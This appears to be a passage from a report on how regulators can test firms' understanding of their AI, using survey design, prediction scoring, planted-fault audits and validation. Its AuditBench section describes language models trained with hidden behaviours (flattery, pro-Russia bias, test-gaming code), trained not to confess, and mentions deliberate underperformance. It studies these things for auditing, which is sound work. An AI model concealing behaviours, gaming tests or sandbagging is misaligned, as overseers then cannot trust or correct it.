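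However, two invented terms will miss many people who overclaim. Someone who claims to know 30% of invented terms has a 49% chance of claiming neither (0.7 × 0.7). Ten invented terms would cut that to about 3%, but the list would need 50 terms to keep the invented ones to a fifth. Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming* counts any familiarity with an invented item as self-enhancement. This is a little harsh, because an honest manager might confuse the Averley drift ratio with a real measure of drift.

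Invented terms also reveal little about sincere mistakes. *Teasing Apart Overclaiming, Overconfidence, and Socially Desirable Responding* (2019) describes low-stakes research on 798 people, in which overclaiming was distinct from overconfidence and from other signs of a flattering self-image. The imaginary bank's risk manager could reject every invented term and still be wrong about the lending model. A regulator would therefore do better to use invented terms to compare groups of firms, for instance by checking whether those claiming complete understanding also claim to know more terms that don't exist. It might tell firms in advance that some terms are fake, since it expects candour from them.

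### Fictional firms

One bank's 6 may mean the same as another's 4. Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of fictional cases that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves, so that researchers can see how each person uses the scale. Harvard University's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* gives examples from health research. People rated their own difficulty in moving around, then rated Paul, who runs 20 km twice a week, and Mary, who jogs 4 km twice a week. For a lending model, the descriptions might be:

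> On the same scale from 1 to 7, how well does each of these firms know which applicants its model gets wrong?
>
> Firm A compares the overall default rate with the model's prediction every month.
>
> Firm B also makes this comparison for each age group and region.
>
> Firm C also does so for applicants with unusual or missing records, and keeps a list of the groups the model gets wrong.

Suppose the imaginary bank rates itself and Firm A 6, and Firms B and C 7. Its rival, a harsher judge, rates itself and Firm C 5, Firm A 2 and Firm B 3. The imaginary bank looks better on the raw ratings, but its rival looks better when each is compared with the fictional firms, because the bank rates itself level with Firm A and the rival rates itself level with Firm C.

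This adjustment assumes that every respondent sees the same level of knowledge in a given description, which the statistical guide *Anchoring Vignettes* calls vignette equivalence. A manager who has never heard of faults caused by missing records may not see why Firm C's extra check matters. The adjustment also assumes that people judge themselves by the standard they apply to others. This is doubtful for a regulated firm, which has a reason to rate itself generously but no reason to do the same for Firm B.

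Vignettes also can't correct a false belief about the facts. If the imaginary bank's manager wrongly thinks that someone checks missing records, the bank will rate itself level with Firm C. The regulator can test that claim against the answer about the last failure. To save space, the regulator can also try out more vignettes than it needs and keep the most informative. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* sets out methods for doing this.

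### Several people at each firm

> Please give these questions to the executive responsible for the model, the person who tests it, and someone who deals with customers who have fallen behind on payments. They should answer without seeing one another's replies.

British government surveys usually rely on one person to answer for each organisation. DSIT's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) interviewed the person most responsible for data in each business. At bigger companies, that person was usually a finance director or chief operating officer, who may rarely deal with any particular model.

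The regulator should publish how much respondents disagree as well as their average rating. For example, it could report that in 30% of firms, executives rated their firm's knowledge at least two points higher than the model's tester did. Disagreement is likely, judging by the research on factories.

If the executive chooses the other two respondents, they may be the people most likely to agree. The regulator could ask for a list of suitable staff and choose from it, though it would still have to trust them not to discuss their answers. Complete sets of answers will also be harder to get. If each person has an 80% chance of replying, independently of the others, only 51% of firms will return all three forms (0.8³).

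### Confidence in checkable statements

> We sorted the applicants you approved in 2024 by age, occupation, region and years lived in Britain. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that no group of more than 200 people defaulted at more than twice the rate the model predicted?

The regulator can check the answer against the firm's records, at every firm or a random sample, and score many such answers together. Harvard University's *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009) argues that any measurement needs a standard of comparison, such as the public records researchers use to check whether people voted. Firms may also answer more accurately if they expect a check, as Mabe and West found for self-ratings of ability.

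A bank could do the calculation before answering this question. The regulator should welcome that, because the imaginary bank would then discover that newcomers to Britain default at three times the predicted rate. But it would find this only because the question mentions years lived in Britain. Statements of this kind test only what the regulator has thought to ask about, so they can't replace the open question about failures.

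### Trying the questions out

Survey researchers test draft questions with cognitive interviews, in which a few people answer the questions and then say how they understood them. Someone who answered "complete understanding" might explain which systems they had in mind, what they thought "complete" required and whose knowledge they counted.

Before its 2025 telephone survey on AI adoption, DSIT held 20 such interviews, 12 of them with businesses that neither used AI nor planned to. All 20 businesses said the questions were clear. DSIT's main change was to stop mentioning AI in the introduction, because some businesses that didn't use it felt the survey wasn't for them. The longer interviews after the survey showed that people can find a question clear without knowing the answer. Asking people whether a question is clear also only produces another self-report, so a better test is to ask them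 to put the question into their own words.

Tests of other official surveys have shown that businesses need examples to recognise AI. After a pilot of 20 interviews, DSIT added named products to its list of AI technologies in the 2024 cyber security survey. After ten cognitive interviews for the *UK Business Data Survey*, DSIT added examples such as Microsoft Copilot in Word to a question about AI built into a business's systems.

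Pilots also expose difficult words. Respondents to the cyber security breaches survey struggled with "pseudonymisation", and some interviewers had trouble pronouncing it, so DSIT removed the term. It also shortened a wordy question about AI use. It had already dropped another AI question after eight cognitive interviews because it judged the question not useful enough to justify the extra length.

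These lessons are about recognising AI and following the wording, but a question about understanding needs more probing. Eight interviews can also miss common problems. If one respondent in ten misreads a question, there is a 43% chance that all eight test respondents will read it correctly (0.9⁸). With 20 respondents, the chance falls to 12%.

### How the two banks come apart

Here is how the imaginary bank and its rival might answer the full set of questions:

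| Question | The imaginary bank | Its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Overall understanding | Complete | Complete |
| Explanation of a likely error | Lists the model's most influential inputs | Describes how a blank payment record can pass for a perfect one |
| Knowledge of which applicants the model gets wrong (1 to 7) | 6 | 5 |
| Last failure | None found; compares the overall default rate with the prediction each month | Found last year by an analyst comparing groups; blanks now recorded as "unknown" and the model retrained |
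| Invented terms claimed, out of two | 0 | 0 |
| Position among the fictional firms | Level with Firm A | Level with Firm C |
| Ratings by executive, tester and debt collector | 6, 5, 2 | 5, 5, 4 |
| Confidence that no large group defaulted at over twice the predicted rate | 95% | 70% |

The imaginary bank still gives itself the higher rating after writing an explanation, and the invented terms don't help tell the banks apart. The answers about the last failure separate them most clearly. The bank's only check would miss a fault affecting 2% of its borrowers, so its answer of "none found" may or may not be good news. The supervisor knows from the debt collector's rating of 2 to telephone them, and the debt collector has noticed many recent arrivals falling behind on their payments.

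Real banks may be harder to tell apart. A bank with the same hidden fault could hire a consultant to write a good explanation, and describe a different failure that it had found and repaired. It would look much like the rival until a supervisor checked the records on newcomers.

### What the better questions cost

Longer questionnaires lose respondents. Nearly half the firms in the 2026 survey of British finance did not complete the full version. Telephone surveys have room for even fewer questions. Pilot interviews for the *UK Business Data Survey* averaged almost 25 minutes against a target of 20, so DSIT cut some questions. It still got answers from fewer than 4% of the businesses on its list. When the pilot for DSIT's *Business data use and productivity study (wave 2)* (2025) also took 25 minutes, the researchers, worried about the response rate and the burden on businesses, shortened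 the interview by three minutes.

Putting some questions to only a random half of the sample saves time but makes the results less precise. In the cyber security breaches survey, it widens the margin of error on a 50% result for businesses from 2.6 percentage points to 3.8. In a survey of about 100 financial firms, the margin would grow more, from roughly 10 points to 14.

Firms will also learn what the regulator is looking for. Invented terms stop working once a list circulates, so the regulator would need new ones for each survey. Firms could also copy Firm C's description into their own explanations. Details of a particular failure are harder to reuse, because the date would show that the answer was old.

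New wording can also prevent comparison with earlier results. DSIT substantially redrafted its questions on cyber crime for the 2023/2024 survey to make them clearer, and can't compare the results with those of earlier years. This matters less for Britain's financial regulators, whose 2024 and 2026 figures on understanding already aren't comparable. They could preserve a trend from now on by asking one unchanged question before the new ones, so that writing an explanation for the new questions doesn't affect the answer to the old one.

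Researchers have tried only some of these changes on organisations. Studies of factories have successfully used managers' concrete examples and have compared several people's answers. Government researchers have used cognitive interviews with businesses and reported what they changed, but they did not measure whether the answers became more accurate. The evidence for invented terms, vignettes and writing an explanation before answering comes from individuals describing themselves. None of this research concerns an organisation's understanding of its AI.

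A regulator that can add only one question should therefore ask about the most recent failure. Similar questions have worked with firms, and a supervisor can check the answer. The question may also prompt a bank that has never looked for such failures to start looking.

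## Tests and audits that do not rely on self-description

A regulator can check a bank's claims about its AI by giving the bank's staff tasks, such as predicting what a model will do, finding a fault that someone has hidden in it, or repairing it within a time limit. Outsiders can also examine the model themselves. Each of these methods has weaknesses, some of which a firm can easily exploit.

### Scoring predictions

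In a scored prediction exercise, a tester gives staff some cases that the system has not yet processed. For each case, staff write down how likely the system is to do some definite thing, such as approve the applicant. The tester collects the answers, runs the cases and calculates a Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

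Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability stated for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose the imaginary bank's risk manager makes 20 yes-or-no predictions about the lending model, is 90% confident in each, and gets 12 right. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is

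(12 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.33.

The manager did worse than a colleague who knew nothing and wrote 50% every time. With the same answers but a stated confidence of 60%, the manager would have scored 0.24. The actual score was 0.09 higher, which is the square of the gap between the 90% claimed and the 60% achieved, so this difference measures how much overconfidence worsened the score.

Exaggerating doesn't help. Someone who believes the probability is p but writes down q can expect a score of

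p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when the report q equals the belief p, so the best policy is to report what one believes. Firms have no such incentive to be candid when a survey asks how well they understand their AI systems.

If a manager is 90% confident in each of 20 predictions but gets only 12 right, that is strong evidence of overconfidence. If each answer really had a 90% chance of being right, a score of 12 or lower would occur in about one in 2,400 exercises. Twenty predictions are still too few to show that the manager knows anything, since a person tossing a coin would get 12 or more right a quarter of the time. A score of 60 out of 100 would be better evidence of knowledge, because a coin-tosser would do at least that well only about 3% of the time.

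A score of 0.25 is also too easy a target for many systems. The imaginary bank's model approves 70% of applicants, so anyone who knows this rate can write "70% likely to approve" on every file and expect to score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Only a manager who reliably scores below 0.21 has shown any knowledge of individual cases.

Tests of chatbots need a further adjustment because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a chatbot quotes the correct early-repayment fee in 70% of conversations, even someone who knows that figure will score 0.21 on average. The tester should therefore compare people who predict answers to the same questions, and not expect scores close to zero.

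### Choosing and weighting the cases

A bank that picks its own test cases will tend to pick ones it finds easy. A random sample is fairer, but consists mostly of ordinary applicants. Newcomers to Britain make up 2% of the applicants the imaginary bank approves, so a random sample of 100 approved files has a 13% chance of including none (0.98¹⁰⁰). A regulator could draw half the cases at random and half from applicants with unusual or missing records, then publish a separate score for each half.

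People who can predict a model's output may still overlook its mistakes, as the experiments with New York apartments showed. The tester could instead have staff predict where the model was wrong, by sorting last year's approved applicants into 50 groups and asking how likely each group is to have defaulted at more than twice the predicted rate. At the imaginary bank, only the newcomers defaulted that often.

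A manager who suspected nothing and wrote 2% for every group would score (49 × 0.02² + 0.98²) / 50, or about 0.020. A manager who wrote 60% for the newcomers, 10% for five other groups and zero for the rest would score about 0.004. Both scores look excellent, but only the second manager would have found the fault. When failures are rare, most of the scores being averaged come from easy predictions that nothing will go wrong.

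The obvious remedy is to make failures count for more, but this can reward false answers. If each failure counted 49 times as much as each non-failure, a manager who believed that every group had a 2% chance of failing would get the best expected score by writing 50%:

(49 × 0.02) / (49 × 0.02 + 0.98) = 0.5.

The tester can avoid this by weighting each group before anyone knows the outcome, based on how much harm a bad prediction could do. The weight then applies whether or not the group fails, so honest probabilities still get the best expected score.

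Staff could cheat by running the cases through a copy of the model, so someone has to supervise the exercise. They could also build a second model that imitates the first. That would be less of a problem if the imitation stayed accurate on unusual cases, because the bank would then have a useful way to predict what its system will do.

### Planted-fault audits

In a planted-fault audit, one team deliberately builds a fault into a system and another tries to find it. The audit therefore has a known right answer, which an ordinary search for faults lacks.

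Anthropic's researchers used the method in 2025 on a model with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. It also cites a 2025 exercise in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

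People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test in which an AI agent does the investigating. They gave each version of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version praised the work of Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third wrote code that stored the expected answers to pass its tests.

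The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The more effective method used past confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

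The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model until it had produced a set amount of text, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any guess was right. The investigator made 16 attempts at each of the 56 models with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set.

| What the investigator could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
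|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers begun on the model's behalf | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus records of an automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

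In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model generated the varied inputs. When the investigator had to generate inputs for the same techniques itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. It often did not use the tools, and it never used plain text continuation in two-thirds of the audits that offered it.

Sometimes investigators had the evidence and still missed the behaviour. Records of one model plainly described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but investigators mistook this for flattery. The data scientists who explained away the spike at age 38 made a similar mistake.

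How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, investigators found the behaviour in 51.3% of audits of the easiest kind of model and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. The easiest models had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. A lab that practised only on these models would overestimate its auditors' ability.

The scoring was also generous, because the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth was right. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the audits didn't measure how often the investigator would raise a false alarm about a model without one. An organisation running its own audit should include some copies without a planted behaviour, because otherwise a team that reports a fault every time will look better than it is.

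### From planted faults to natural ones

Software engineers have long planted faults in programs to estimate how many real ones remain, a technique called error seeding. Suppose a tester plants 20 faults in a copy of the imaginary bank's lending system. The bank's analysts find 15 of them, along with 6 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the analysts find about 75% of both kinds. The system therefore had about 6 / 0.75 = 8 real faults, of which about two remain unfound.

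The result of that calculation depends heavily on its assumption. If natural faults are half as easy to find as planted ones, the analysts catch only 37.5% of them, which means the system had about 16 and ten remain. Nothing in the audit shows which figure is right, although a tester can make the assumption more plausible by planting copies of faults that have occurred at other banks.

Planted faults in language models may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas a natural problem may be more spread out. Failing an audit that uses planted faults is therefore more informative than passing it. A team that misses an obvious planted fault will probably miss better-hidden natural faults, but a team that finds the planted fault may still miss the natural ones.

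A bank doesn't need to retrain a model to run a planted-fault audit. A tester could copy the lending software and make the copy record monthly income as annual income for people who apply by phone. The model would be unchanged, as it was when the bank's software turned blanks into zeros. The bank could run the same test on a rented model, since it controls the data it sends to the supplier.

To test mechanistic understanding, the tester should require the team to name the cause of the fault and repair it. A team that reports only that phone applicants get strange scores has found the fault but hasn't yet explained it.

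### Incident drills and records

Testers can also plant a fault to measure how quickly an organisation responds. In an incident drill, a tester introduces the fault without warning into a copy of the system that feeds the usual monitoring screens, then records how long staff take to notice the problem, identify its cause and repair it. The copy doesn't make real decisions, so customers are safe.

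Organisations can calculate the same times from real incidents. OpenAI took about two days to recognise that its 2025 update was sycophantic and another two to restore the old model. How long it took to diagnose the cause is unknown, because its explanation was only provisional. Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation into its misdirected requests.

Average detection times can mislead because they leave out faults that nobody noticed. Suppose one bank finds five of ten planted faults in a day each and never finds the others. A second bank finds the same five in a day each and the other five after three weeks. The first bank's average is one day and the second's is 11 days, although the second did better. The tester should set a deadline and report the share of faults that staff found before it.

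The tester also has to check the repair by rerunning the original cases along with some ordinary ones, because staff may have silenced an alarm or sent the affected applicants elsewhere without removing the cause.

Records made in advance can show whether an organisation anticipated a failure. A bank, for example, could write down the 20 failures it most expects in the coming year and give the list to an outsider. If the bank then discovered eight failures and three were on the list, it would have anticipated 38% of the failures it found. The list needs a limit, since a bank could otherwise name 500 failures, and each entry has to be specific, since one like "data problems" would match almost anything.

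An organisation can anticipate a failure without preparing for it, as OpenAI found with sycophancy. An outsider reviewing the list of anticipated failures should therefore ask which check would detect each one. Drills can then show whether the checks work. This is hard to learn from records alone if the bank rarely looks for faults.

### Model validation in banks

Banks already have specialists who check their colleagues' models for faults. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and can get it changed. The experts need enough knowledge to judge the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing for colleagues to act on their findings.

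Validators of a bank's models examine each model's design and its developers' assumptions. They also compare the model's outputs with what happened, a check the Federal Reserve calls outcomes analysis, and the bank continues to monitor the model in use. When a bank buys a model, it may not get the supplier's code or data, but regulators still recommend validating the model and checking its results.

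Validators could use outcomes analysis to find the fault in the imaginary bank's model if they looked at newcomers separately. Among 200 newcomers, the model would predict about 6 defaults and the bank would see about 18, far too many to be explained by chance. Validators could search 50 groups for such gaps, but with the usual 5% threshold they should expect two or three false alarms even if the model were perfect.

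A validator who defined the job narrowly might also miss the fault. The agencies' definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, such as the code that turns blanks into zeros. But the agencies also recommend critically examining the quality of a model's inputs, which should lead a careful validator to the blanks.

The quality of validation depends on the validators. The agencies acknowledge that serious risk can remain even after rigorous validation. A bank could learn how much its own validators miss by planting faults for them to find.

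*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates American national banks, states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of these systems under the general expectations that apply. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

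Testing methods are least settled for some of the AI systems that are hardest to test. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC as expecting that banks "may consider expanding" generative and agentic AI into important financial decisions. The OCC also warned that these systems are hard to explain and that the industry's methods for validating them are still developing.

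### What the FCA tests and finds

In Britain, the FCA helps some firms test AI before they use it widely. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms for its AI Live Testing programme. The seven firms in the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, worked with the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, on evaluating and monitoring their systems. FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026) reports that the second group began in April 2026 and was due to finish by the end of the year.

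The programme coaches firms more than it tests them. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, describes it as a flexible space for trying out services in real-world conditions with the regulator's support. Supervisors can watch a system being used with real customers, which they can't do through a questionnaire. But firms apply to take part, so the participants are probably more confident or better prepared than most, and their results would be a poor guide to the 196 firms in the 2026 survey.

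AI bought from suppliers is also a problem for live testing. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* reports that some respondents to the FCA's consultation on the programme were worried about data quality and how much they could see of suppliers' models. A firm can test how a supplier's model behaves with the firm's customers, but may not be able to find out why it behaves that way.

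The FCA drew on live testing, supervision and talks with industry for *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, published on 19 October 2026. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the FCA publication's main subjects as the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The lawyers expect supervisors to examine firms' AI more closely, and advise firms to have evidence ready that they meet the FCA's expectations.

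One of the FCA's concerns was the risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Most firms in the 2026 survey said they relied on vendor assurance, which is consistent with that concern. The FCA's warning is useful support for their answers because it rests partly on what supervisors saw.

According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms, and lawyers expect it to take action. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many firms the FCA examined and how it chose them. The failings could also range from a small gap in a firm's paperwork to a model that harms customers.

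David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complains that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). The FCA has since published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Examples of good practice help a firm to improve, but a regulator that wants to compare firms needs to give them the same test.

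### Outside evaluation of frontier models

Independent organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute examine the most advanced models, so developers' claims about the risks can be challenged. Outside testers have less reason than developers to sound reassuring, and they may think of tests that the developers missed.

These tests and audits usually depend on the developer for access, which affects what they can find. The 2025 exercise on deliberately underperforming models shows that auditors may need more than a model's inputs and outputs. Looking inside a model doesn't guarantee success either. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but on average made results slightly worse on the models trained more strongly not to confess.

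Developers could test outside auditors' methods by having them audit several practice models, some with planted faults, before they examine the real one. If the auditors found few of the planted faults, a clean report on the real model would be weak evidence that it had no faults. The test would be less informative if the real model recognised that it was being evaluated and the practice models did not.

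### What the law asks for

Laws can require an organisation to state that it understands its AI, provide documents, or demonstrate its understanding. Most current rules rely on documents.

British financial regulators have no separate rulebook for AI. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* describes the FCA's approach as technology-neutral and focused on outcomes. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance left two main regimes in place: the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Neither regime tests firms on how their models work, but an executive may have to show afterwards what the firm knew and did.

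Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has expected banks to have their models independently validated if they use approved internal models to set their capital.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring organisations to understand their AI systems. It classes most systems for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that human overseers can understand their capabilities and limits, monitor them and spot unexpected behaviour. Organisations using the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't prescribe a test of what overseers know, so a bank may offer a training certificate as evidence, although an exercise in predicting the system's behaviour would be more convincing. These duties were originally due to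 start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give applicants they refuse the specific reasons for the refusal. A lender can do this without knowing much about how its model fails. The imaginary bank's fault would never appear in those reasons, because its model wrongly approved the newcomers rather than refusing them.

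| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime and Consumer Duty | Regulated financial firms | Documents and evidence of customers' outcomes |
| UK principles on model risk | Banks with approved internal capital models | Documents and independent validation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and users of systems such as credit scoring | Documents and competent overseers, with no set test |
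| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | A demonstration, through evaluations that include attempts to make the model misbehave |
| US guidance on model risk | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Recommended validation, which is not enforceable |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | A statement of reasons for each refusal |
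| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Large developers of frontier models | Published safety plans and reports |

Requiring organisations to produce documents is still useful, because people must decide what to write and outsiders can later hold them to it. Outsiders could check American defence contractors' scores for the same reason. But a bank could write a full account of how it monitors its lending model without discovering that it monitors the wrong thing.

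### Choosing a test

The ratings below are rough judgements of how each method would work at a typical organisation.

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Understanding tested | How easy it is to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored prediction | Low: a few hours of staff time | Unseen cases and a way to run them | Behavioural | Hard if an outsider picks the cases and supervises |
| Planted-fault audit | High: days or weeks of specialists' time | A copy that the tester can alter | Behavioural, and mechanistic if the team must explain and repair the fault | Hard unless the team learns of the fault |
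| Incident drill | Medium | A copy linked to the usual monitoring | Detection, diagnosis and repair | Easy if staff know the date |
| Incident records | Low | Logs and a dated list of expected failures | Anticipating failures | Easy for a firm that rarely looks for faults |
| Bank model validation | Medium to high | The model, its data and its documents | Mostly behavioural, some mechanistic | Depends on the validators' independence |
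| FCA AI Live Testing | High for each firm | A willing firm and a system close to use | Behavioural | Firms decide whether to apply |
| Outside evaluation of a frontier model | High | The model, and preferably its internals and training records | Mostly behavioural, some mechanistic | The developer may limit access, and the model may recognise the test |

Scored prediction suits a regulator best, because it takes little enough staff time to use at many firms and gives comparable results. Two supervisors spending a day at each of 40 randomly chosen firms would need 80 working days in total. If a third of the firms had claimed complete understanding, the regulator could check about 13 such claims. That is too few for a precise error rate, as the margin of error could be as wide as 27 percentage points either way. The results would still be the first direct evidence of whether firms that make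 the claim predict their systems better than firms that don't. Some firms' applicants may be easier to predict than others', so the regulator should compare firms by how far they beat a simple guess such as "70% likely to approve".

A firm that uses AI would learn more by running drills and planting faults in the parts of the system that it controls. The imaginary bank could start by blanking out one field at a time in a copy of its lending system to see whether anyone notices. It could do this without help from a supplier, and the test would probably have exposed the problem with missing payment records.

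An AI lab has the resources to plant faults in the model itself and test whether auditors find them. It also has enough access to the model to require auditors to identify a fault's cause as well as its symptoms. One team should plant the faults and another should look for them, and the lab should vary its methods of planting them. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend this variety because nobody knows which kind of planted fault most resembles the problems that future models will have.
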